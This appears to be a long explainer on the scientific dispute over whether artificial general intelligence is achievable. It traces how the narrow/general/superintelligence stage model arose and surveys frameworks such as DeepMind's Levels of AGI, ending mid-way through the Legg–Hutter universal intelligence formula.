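# Is artificial general intelligence achievable? The scientific dispute and the three-stage model of AI

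## What the scientists disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and scientists still disagree about whether AGI is achievable. Two statements from the autumn of 2026 show the extremes of the disagreement. In September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In October, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated their book's thesis that AGI is "mathematically impossible".

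Huang was congratulating OpenAI, an Nvidia customer, on a new model, GPT-6 Astra. His post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, says OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in similar terms. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, specify that they are ruling out a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings. They rule it out because they think mathematics cannot adequately model anything as complex as a human organism.

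### Narrow, general and superintelligent machines

Narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or family of tasks but cannot transfer that ability to others. The usual example is a chess program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show what generality adds. The program cannot do the dishes or diagnose a patient, while a human player can also work out why an opponent left the room in anger and later write about it in a novel. Superintelligence (ASI), the stage beyond AGI, is a machine far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

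Breadth and level of ability can vary separately. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People often confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say “AGI” really mean superintelligence.

An exchange in November 2026 shows how easily the meanings of these terms shift. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence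 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) recounts. On the definition above, LeCun had the stronger argument, because even the most famous proof shows ability in only one field, and superintelligence requires ability in nearly all of them.

### What a machine does and what it feels

Other people who ask about AGI want to know whether the machine is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences. This dispute is instead about intelligence, which concerns whether a system can solve new problems, learn, plan and hold a conversation. A machine might conceivably do all of that and feel nothing, just as an animal can feel pain and be unable to do arithmetic.

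Both sides argue about behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith, who are thoroughgoing materialists, argue that no program can reproduce what human beings do. They do not appeal to a soul or to inner experience. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to machine learning, argued from behaviour in a *Nature* commentary early in 2026 that AGI is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their method. We infer that other people understand from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and the others would treat machines the same way.

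The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments beneath that post. He argued that an enormous look-up table holding a suitable reply to every possible typed input would give all the right answers, but nobody would think it intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but his point is the conceptual one that good outputs are evidence of intelligence only in combination with what we know about how they were produced. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, who studies both AI and human cognition, similarly distinguishes seeming to understand language from understanding it as people do.

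This is a serious objection to calling a machine "intelligent". It has much less force against a forecast that machines will match people at research or office work, because that forecast is about outputs and the objection is about how the machine works. Whether the machine feels anything is a separate question, which neither Maudlin's table nor a high test score would settle.

### Algorithms, networks and benchmarks

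An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or device can follow without using judgement, like the school method for long division. Turing gave the idea a mathematical form in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. It is very slow, but given enough time it can do anything an ordinary computer can, so it is the standard for judging what can be computed. A problem is computable if a Turing machine can work out the answer in a finite number of steps. A computable problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no real computer would finish.

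Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are in effect long formulas full of adjustable numbers. A simple one computes C·σ(Ax + b), where x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The network multiplies x by one set of adjustable numbers (A), adds another set (b), applies a fixed non-linear function (σ) and combines the results using a third set (C). Large networks stack many such layers.

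A training program sets those numbers automatically. It runs the network on many examples, measures the average error of the network's outputs, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Landgrebe and Smith centre their case on a limitation of this method. A small average error on the examples guarantees good performance on new cases only if the new cases follow the same statistical pattern, known as the training distribution.

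A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. GPT-6 Astra and Claude are both language models. Scientists disagree about how much a machine can learn from predicting words. Agüera y Arcas argues that the task is special because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. LeCun thinks language models have succeeded "because language is easy" and that the physical world is the hard part, according to Kahn's (2026) report from the World Economic Forum, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

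No benchmark is generally accepted as a test for AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves one when its fix passes the project's tests. The AGI Society lists many candidate tests for AGI, including Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation, and proposals that a machine should hold down ordinary jobs.

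### Four questions in one

"Is AGI achievable?" can mean any of the following:

1. Is it possible in principle? It is, if no law of physics, logic or mathematics rules it out, whatever the cost.
2. Is it feasible? It is, if people could build it with the time, data, energy and computing power they could really have.
3. Do present methods suffice, or does it take a different kind of machine from today's language models?
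4. What would count as having it?

LeCun and Barry Smith agree about present methods but strongly disagree about whether AGI is feasible, which shows why the two questions should be kept separate. Both believe that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, so either could be described as a sceptic about AGI. Smith's reason is that he thinks no machine ever will. LeCun left the technology company Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to pursue a different approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

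Van Rooij and colleagues think the AI industry is wrong to infer that artificial general intelligence is feasible because it is possible. They take as a motto the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm produces human behaviour. But they deny that anyone could find such an algorithm, or a close enough imitation, by training on examples of that behaviour.

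The most confusion comes from the question of what would count as AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. That same year Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that future generations would recognise the best models of the time as the first true examples of AGI. Yet in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Davos that far stronger models were "nowhere near" AGI.

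Those two verdicts are compatible because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require only generality, while Hassabis requires every cognitive capability humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI is here, near or possible to unstated differences in definition like this one. That is probably right, but some of the dispute would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Smith and LeCun both mean human-level intelligence, and they still disagree about whether a machine can have it.

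On a more radical view, the question has no answer as it stands. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, noted that researchers dispute whether the term means anything coherent. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, want the field to give it up as a goal, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes the view by defining AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), rather than a property of a machine alone. A system A is general relative to a set of tasks T, a distribution μ over those tasks, a standard of performance Π and a budget of resources B. A claim of AGI that leaves out μ is "formally ill-posed". Even when μ is specified, a small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI.

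*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) replies that the term AGI is coherent if it means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert. Today's systems have not yet met that standard, because their ability is jagged. They beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. But no single person performs all tasks at expert level either, so by this standard no human being has general intelligence.

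### Five positions

Most answers fall into one of five groups, and each leans heavily on a single premise.

| Position | A holder | The premise it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Landgrebe and Smith | Computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being |
| Possible but infeasible | van Rooij and colleagues | Building AGI means learning human-like behaviour from human data, and that problem is intractable |
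| Feasible, but not by present methods | LeCun | Human-level intelligence requires predicting the consequences of actions in the world, which language models cannot do |
| Near or already here | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Behaviour is good enough evidence of intelligence in a machine, as it is in a person |
| The question is ill-formed | *The Relativity of AGI* | Competence exists only relative to stated tasks and resources |

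Landgrebe and Smith concede that a brain might be open to simulation in principle, if someone had the right equations and an exact description of its starting state. They claim that nobody can ever obtain these. Because this is a claim about the limits of human knowledge, their position is closer to that of van Rooij and colleagues than the phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests. But Landgrebe and Smith hold that the necessary models are out of reach, while van Rooij and colleagues hold that a suitable algorithm exists and that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

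The intractability argument concerns attempts to reach AGI by learning from samples of human behaviour. It assumes that engineers have perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it would also apply to better versions of this approach. Ruling out other approaches would require a different argument.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine with such a model could plan by trying out actions in advance. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Paris on 16 September 2026, after the release of Astra, again denied that language models were a viable path to human-like intelligence. Hassabis holds a milder version of this view. At Davos he thought AGI might need one or two more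 breakthroughs, naming gaps such as continuous learning and long-term memory, and put it five to ten years away, an estimate he has since shortened. LeCun told the audience at Brown that within five years we might, at best, be convinced that we are on a good path.

Optimists who say AGI is "near" and those who say it is "already here" may be applying different standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at Davos that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Chen and the other three require less. Johnson's account of their commentary for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the four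 do not require because few humans ever manage it. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and they published that judgement about seven months before OpenAI released Astra.

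## How narrow, general and super intelligence became the three stages of AI

People working on different problems named the three stages over some forty years, although the stages look like parts of one theory. The last stage, superintelligence, was named first.

### Ultraintelligence and superintelligence

The statistician Irving John Good introduced the "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes the definition in *Technological Singularity*: a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that people would more probably than not build the first ultraintelligent machine before the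 end of the twentieth century. They did not, but Good (1965) also predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which still seems plausible.

This definition compares the machine with the cleverest people and does not involve human-level machines. Good's argument starts only once somebody has built the machine.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The same definition appears in an earlier draft (Bostrom, 1997). The definition leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can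 do things no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom points out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted on the site Likewise, words the definition slightly differently, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

All three definitions require breadth, but they differ over whom the machine has to outperform. Good's definition requires it to outdo the cleverest person at everything, and Bostrom's earlier wording requires it to outdo the best brains at almost everything. The 2014 wording refers only to "humans", without specifying which ones. A machine that far outperformed the average adult in almost every field, but lost to the best specialists, could arguably meet the 2014 definition and would fail the other two.

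Bostrom also added a human-level machine as the step before Good's ultraintelligent machine. He argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI because AIs would then help to build better AIs. That gave the sequence its last two stages, though the middle one still had no settled name.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

One candidate for that name was "strong AI", which already meant something else. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had introduced "weak" and "strong" AI as names for two claims about computers and the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle did not object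 to weak AI.

Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentions this. Searle imagined a man doing such a program's work by hand. The man knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

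Whether or not Searle's argument is right, it puts no limit on what a program can do. He assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so a machine could pass every test of general ability and Searle would still deny that its program gave it a mind. Supporters of strong AI, meanwhile, were prepared to credit Schank's program with understanding, even though it was extremely narrow. Searle's terms "strong" and "weak" concern whether a machine has a mind, not how broad its abilities are.

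### How the middle stage got its name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which the physicist Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence could not contain. He needed a term for machines that could replace people throughout such a war economy, from running a mine to planning a battle. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would "rival or surpass" the brain in complexity and speed, could learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military operation that calls for intelligence. Under his definition, such systems did not have to be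 "conscious".

Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers both AGI and superintelligence as people now use the terms. He didn't separate them because he thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it in practice, since it would never tire and manufacturers could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. He also expected real systems to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

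The term did not spread until others coined it again, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls deciding that this title was too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but thought it better than the alternatives. Springer published the book in 2005, a series of AGI conferences began the next year, and Goertzel learned about Gubrud only later.

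The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* also appeared in 2005, was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed insulting to the builders of existing systems, since IBM's Deep Blue was strong at chess, and Searle had already given the phrase a specific meaning in philosophy. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word is an overstatement, because no real intelligence is totally general. LeCun later used the same point to object to the whole idea of AGI. Kurzweil's "narrow" remained in use as the opposite of "general".

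### How the two pairs merged

Later explainers mostly ignored the problem with Searle. IBM says AGI is "also known as Strong AI". Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Weak AI (Narrow AI)* equates weak with narrow and strong with general. Coursera's *What Is Artificial Narrow Intelligence?* gives a new reason for the word, saying that people may call narrow AI weak because of "its task limitations". Bostrom had already added to the confusion in his 1998 paper, which used "strong AI" for highly capable AI and mentioned a "weak superintelligence", meaning a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster.

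Treating AGI and strong AI as the same thing leads to misunderstandings. A student who has learned the terms this way and then reads Searle's argument against strong AI will naturally take it for a proof that AGI is impossible. A company that announces AGI will seem to be announcing a machine with a mind, when it has only offered evidence of what the machine can do.

### Urban's road from ANI to ASI

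By 2015 all the labels existed, and Bostrom had already connected human-level AI to superintelligence. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a long essay on the blog Wait But Why, laid out the full sequence for a general audience and gave the stages the matching abbreviations ANI, AGI and ASI. In the audio edition that the training organisation BlueDot Impact made for its courses, the headings run from a present-day world of ANI through "The Road From ANI to AGI" to "The Road From AGI to ASI". Urban's version was the one that spread, though someone else may have lined up the three stages earlier.

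Urban's essay spread quickly. Within five months, Guan (2015) recommended it as a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute. The business school publication Knowledge at Wharton repeated Urban's account, including the expectation that superintelligence would soon follow AGI. Software vendors also adopted the scheme. Akinwale's *From Siri to Superintelligence*, on the website of the company Jitterbit, presents "the three stages of AI development" as an evolution from specialised tools to superhuman intelligence.

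The definitions changed as they spread. Urban defines narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency at a specific thing", such as working out when a car's anti-lock brakes should engage. This sets a minimum level of skill, so a chess program that plays badly would not even count as narrow AI. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, asks instead whether a system can generalise what it has learned to very different contexts, and a chess program is narrow by that test however well it plays.

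IBM's explainer classifies ChatGPT as narrow AI because it is limited to the single task of text-based chat. But chat is a medium people use for many tasks, including drafting contracts, correcting programs and working on proofs. People wouldn't call a scholar's intelligence narrow just because the scholar communicated only by letter.

The terms for the upper end of the scale became equally confused. The management scholars El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, for example, introduces "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one thing and then calls it strong AI too. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane respond by adding a fourth stage.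 They reserve "ultraintelligence", Good's original word for the last stage, for a machine that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture.

### Three claims in one model

The stage model combines three claims, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject the others:

1. Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are distinct categories.
2. They arrive in that order.
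3. Each stage leads to the next.

Popular accounts are most categorical about the order of the stages. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?* states that technology must achieve AGI before superintelligence is possible. Much of this is true by definition, since a machine far better than people at nearly everything is also at least as good as people at nearly everything. But this does not mean there will ever be a period when machines are roughly at the human level. Gubrud doubted there would be one in 1997, and Goertzel doubts it for a similar reason. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so a machine that finally matches people in every domain will be vastly superhuman in many of them. Goertzel therefore prefers "human-capable" to "human-level". On this view, a machine reaches AGI when its weakest ability matches ours, and the gap between AGI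 and superintelligence could be small.

Careless definitions can even allow a machine to reach the third stage before the second. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define AGI as able to perform any cognitive task that a human can, and superintelligence as far beyond the best human brains in virtually all domains. A machine that couldn't tell jokes but far surpassed the best humans at everything else would then be a superintelligence without being an AGI.

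The three-stage model holds that narrow AI leads to AGI and AGI leads to superintelligence, but the argument for the second transition is much stronger. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor. The strength of this mechanism depends on factors such as computing power and the difficulty of the research, which are discussed with Google DeepMind's attempt to replace the three stages with numbered levels. Good's argument does not support the transition from narrow AI to AGI. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but could not design a more general system. People who expect narrow AI to become general are usually extrapolating from a run of successes, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked as the first-step fallacy.

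Someone can also believe in the later transition while doubting that the categories are distinct. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects a "gradual, messy series of innovations" that progressively blurs the line between narrow AI and AGI. Yet Bess also describes machines crossing a threshold after which, many experts believe, they could start to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the threshold is the ability to do AI research and has little to do with generality. That may well be the better definition, because Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines, whether or not it can also cook or console a friend.

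Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible, and van Rooij and colleagues think it is infeasible, yet both use the label. They have little choice, because anyone who denies that something can exist has to say what it is, and companies are promising it under the name AGI. By using the label, they accept that human ability is a sensible standard for the second stage. They also accept that the categories are distinct, a claim they need more than the optimists do. An optimist can suppose that narrow AI gradually becomes AGI without caring where the line falls, but someone who holds that narrow AI works and AGI will never arrive has to explain where improvement stops and why. Landgrebe and Smith put the limit at complex systems, and van Rooij and colleagues put it at the amount of computation required.

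These sceptics could accept the claims about what would happen after AGI, because those claims don't imply that AGI can be built. For example, they could agree with Good that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one.

### Whether narrow AI shades into AGI

Goertzel reports that the field is far from any consensus on whether narrow AI and AGI lie on a continuum. In 2014 he named one side of the disagreement the "core AGI hypothesis". It holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong capacity to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from doing the same with narrower systems. Most researchers associated with the AGI conferences have worked from some version of this hypothesis. The AI industry has mostly bet instead that the difference is one of quantity and that larger models trained on more data will close the gap.

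Goertzel's practical sign of a narrow system is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it when its task or setting changes a little, whereas people adapt to such changes by themselves. Language models are harder to classify because they can handle many changes of task. Goertzel still classed them as narrow in 2023, explaining that the scope of their narrowness is broader than any individual human mind, and suggested "closed-scope" as a better term. The models can do much of what the internet contains examples of, but they remain tied to the state of human knowledge when they were trained. Human intelligence is more open-ended. Goertzel notes, for example, that a century ago nobody knew how to do many of the tasks now found online.

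Whenever a language model proves a new theorem, the result challenges this account, since the internet contained no such proof to learn from. A defender could fairly answer that proving theorems is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new. But it is strange to call a scope closed if it includes unsolved problems, and if every new success counts as inside the scope after the fact, the core AGI hypothesis becomes very hard to test. Its supporters would do better to name in advance some tasks that a closed-scope system should fail.

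### A proposed stage between narrow and general

In May 2026 Boris Kriuk's monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* accepted that there is a real gap between narrow AI and AGI and proposed a missing stage to fill it. The proposal is based on hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a system, as opposed to the numbers that training adjusts automatically. They include the number of layers in a network, the size of each adjustment during training and the rule for when to stop. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred.

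A system shows artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it performs competitively across diverse tasks without hyperparameters set by people. This definition gives four stages. Narrow systems leave many hyperparameters for the user to set. Automated systems tune those settings with other algorithms, which have hyperparameters of their own. Adaptive systems need none from the user, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk says that no fully adaptive system exists yet.

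Kriuk argues against relying on scale by assessing large models on three properties that a bridge from narrow to general AI would need. The models do extremely well on coverage, the range of tasks they can handle. They do less well at adapting without human help, because somebody still has to choose the prompt, the examples for further training or the documents to retrieve. They have made essentially no progress at changing their own structure. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers remains a language model even when the problem suits a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions). Kriuk concludes that scaling has produced a broader form of narrow intelligence, and compares it to a very long pier that extends our reach without crossing the gap.

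The proposal is attractive because hyperparameters are easy to count, and nobody has managed to quantify generality itself. But the count measures how much a system depends on its builders, not how much it can do. If choosing a prompt is tuning, then so is briefing a new colleague, and people need a lot of briefing. The demand for structural change also looks too strict. A person whose problem suits a decision tree can write the questions down and work through them without restructuring their brain, and a language model that can write and run programs can do the same.

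Kriuk's top stage also requires a machine to form its own goals, which Gubrud's original 1997 definition did not. A machine that could run any factory or plan any battle on request, but never set its own goals, would meet Gubrud's definition but rank as adaptive at best on Kriuk's scale.

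## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the step to superintelligence

Kriuk measured progress by how much help a system needs from its builders. Google DeepMind's framework, the best-known attempt to put numbers on the three stages, instead compares a system's results with people's. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The team, which included Shane Legg, hoped the ratings would give people a common language, as the numbered levels of driving automation had done for self-driving cars.

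### The grid of performance and generality

The grid below shows the levels with some of the team's examples from September 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
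| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso (since renamed "Exceptional") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

AlphaGo only plays the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues judged that it did so better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT could attempt almost any task in text. Morris and colleagues rated it Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right.

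A system can be superhuman at a narrow task long before any system is general. This is hard to see in the three-stage model, which puts performance and generality on one scale. AlphaFold reached the highest performance level for narrow systems without becoming more general. ChatGPT is classed as a general system, but at the lowest level.

Some disputes over whether AGI has arrived are between people who agree about what a model can do but set the threshold for AGI at different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which requires only generality, at Emerging AGI (Level 1). They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, three levels higher, at Level 4. They think Competent AGI (Level 2) fits most other definitions best.

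Some of the placements are hard to defend. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs at Level 5 in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it is not AI. That judgement depends on how a calculator works, yet their first principle is that definitions should concern capabilities, not processes.

The comparison group causes more trouble, because above the Emerging level the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A Competent AGI would have to match the median accountant at accounting, the median radiologist at reading scans and the median translator at translating. No human would meet this standard or the expert-level definition of AGI.

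Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks count and how many a system must master, though they expected the share to be very high and below 100%. These choices matter a great deal for jagged systems. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the pass mark is 90. A system that beats all humans at 89 tasks but performs like an unskilled person at the other 11 is only an Emerging AGI. It ranks below a Competent AGI that just reaches the skilled median at 90 tasks and excels at none, even though most employers would probably prefer the Emerging system.

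*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) treats this kind of unevenness as a strategy. It uses the grid to plot a path from Emerging to Expert AGI through "specialized generalist" systems, arguing that broad systems at the two lowest AI levels struggle to produce much value.

### Generality by degrees

DeepMind's grid has five levels of AI performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They are interested in regulation, where breadth matters because a specialised system is unlikely to harm many sectors at once. Their scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo gets G.1 for mastering a single task. A Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because driving combines related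 tasks, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles. DeepMind's grid would class both as narrow. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 for working across domains that call for different abilities.

This is a fair objection to the table, but not to the definition behind it, because a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the opposite weakness. It measures breadth without specifying how well a system has to do each task, so its levels mean little. ChatGPT-3.5 is placed at G.3, "multiple task domain mastery", even though Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT little better than an unskilled person at most things.

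### A profile of ten faculties

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single level with a profile of ten faculties of general intelligence, based on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

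They propose a test in three steps:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training and that outsiders have checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

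The result is ten separate scores, so a high score in one area cannot hide a failure in another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

They also changed the comparison group from people with the relevant skill to educated adults in general. This requires less specialised knowledge, but beating the median on all ten faculties is still hard. If the ten scores were independent, one person in 1,024 would manage it. The real share would be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it would still be well below half, so a machine that managed it would be better rounded than a typical person.

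The framework is a plan for measuring AI systems, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which are among the faculties that matter most to the dispute, lack good tests. They also do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, because it is hard to score objectively. A machine could therefore get the top score in all ten faculties and still not meet Hassabis's standard, which requires the creativity of the greatest scientists.

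### How far superintelligence lies beyond AGI

In June 2026 another DeepMind team, which included Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might follow AGI, and later revised it. The report defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ because a Competent AGI has to read a medical scan as well as the median person trained to do it, and the median human cannot read one.

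Their standard for superintelligence is far higher. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so at least about ten times faster, across virtually all areas of human activity. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

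Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community, whereas Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform them. This difference affects the argument over whether there will be any real gap between AGI and superintelligence, because the size of the gap depends largely on where the threshold for superintelligence is set. Goertzel expected a small gap because the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks. Genewein and colleagues accept that reason, but they set the threshold so high that a machine equal to human experts in every field would still fall short of it.

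Applying this standard directly would take tens of thousands of experts, ten years and a ban on modern software. Genewein and colleagues admit that such a benchmark would be completely impractical, so they look to mathematics for a firmer basis.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts. They turned this into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

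Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, which includes both how a world behaves and what it rewards. It is in effect a task.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is finite.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's score, the total reward it can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
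- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the task, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its scores.

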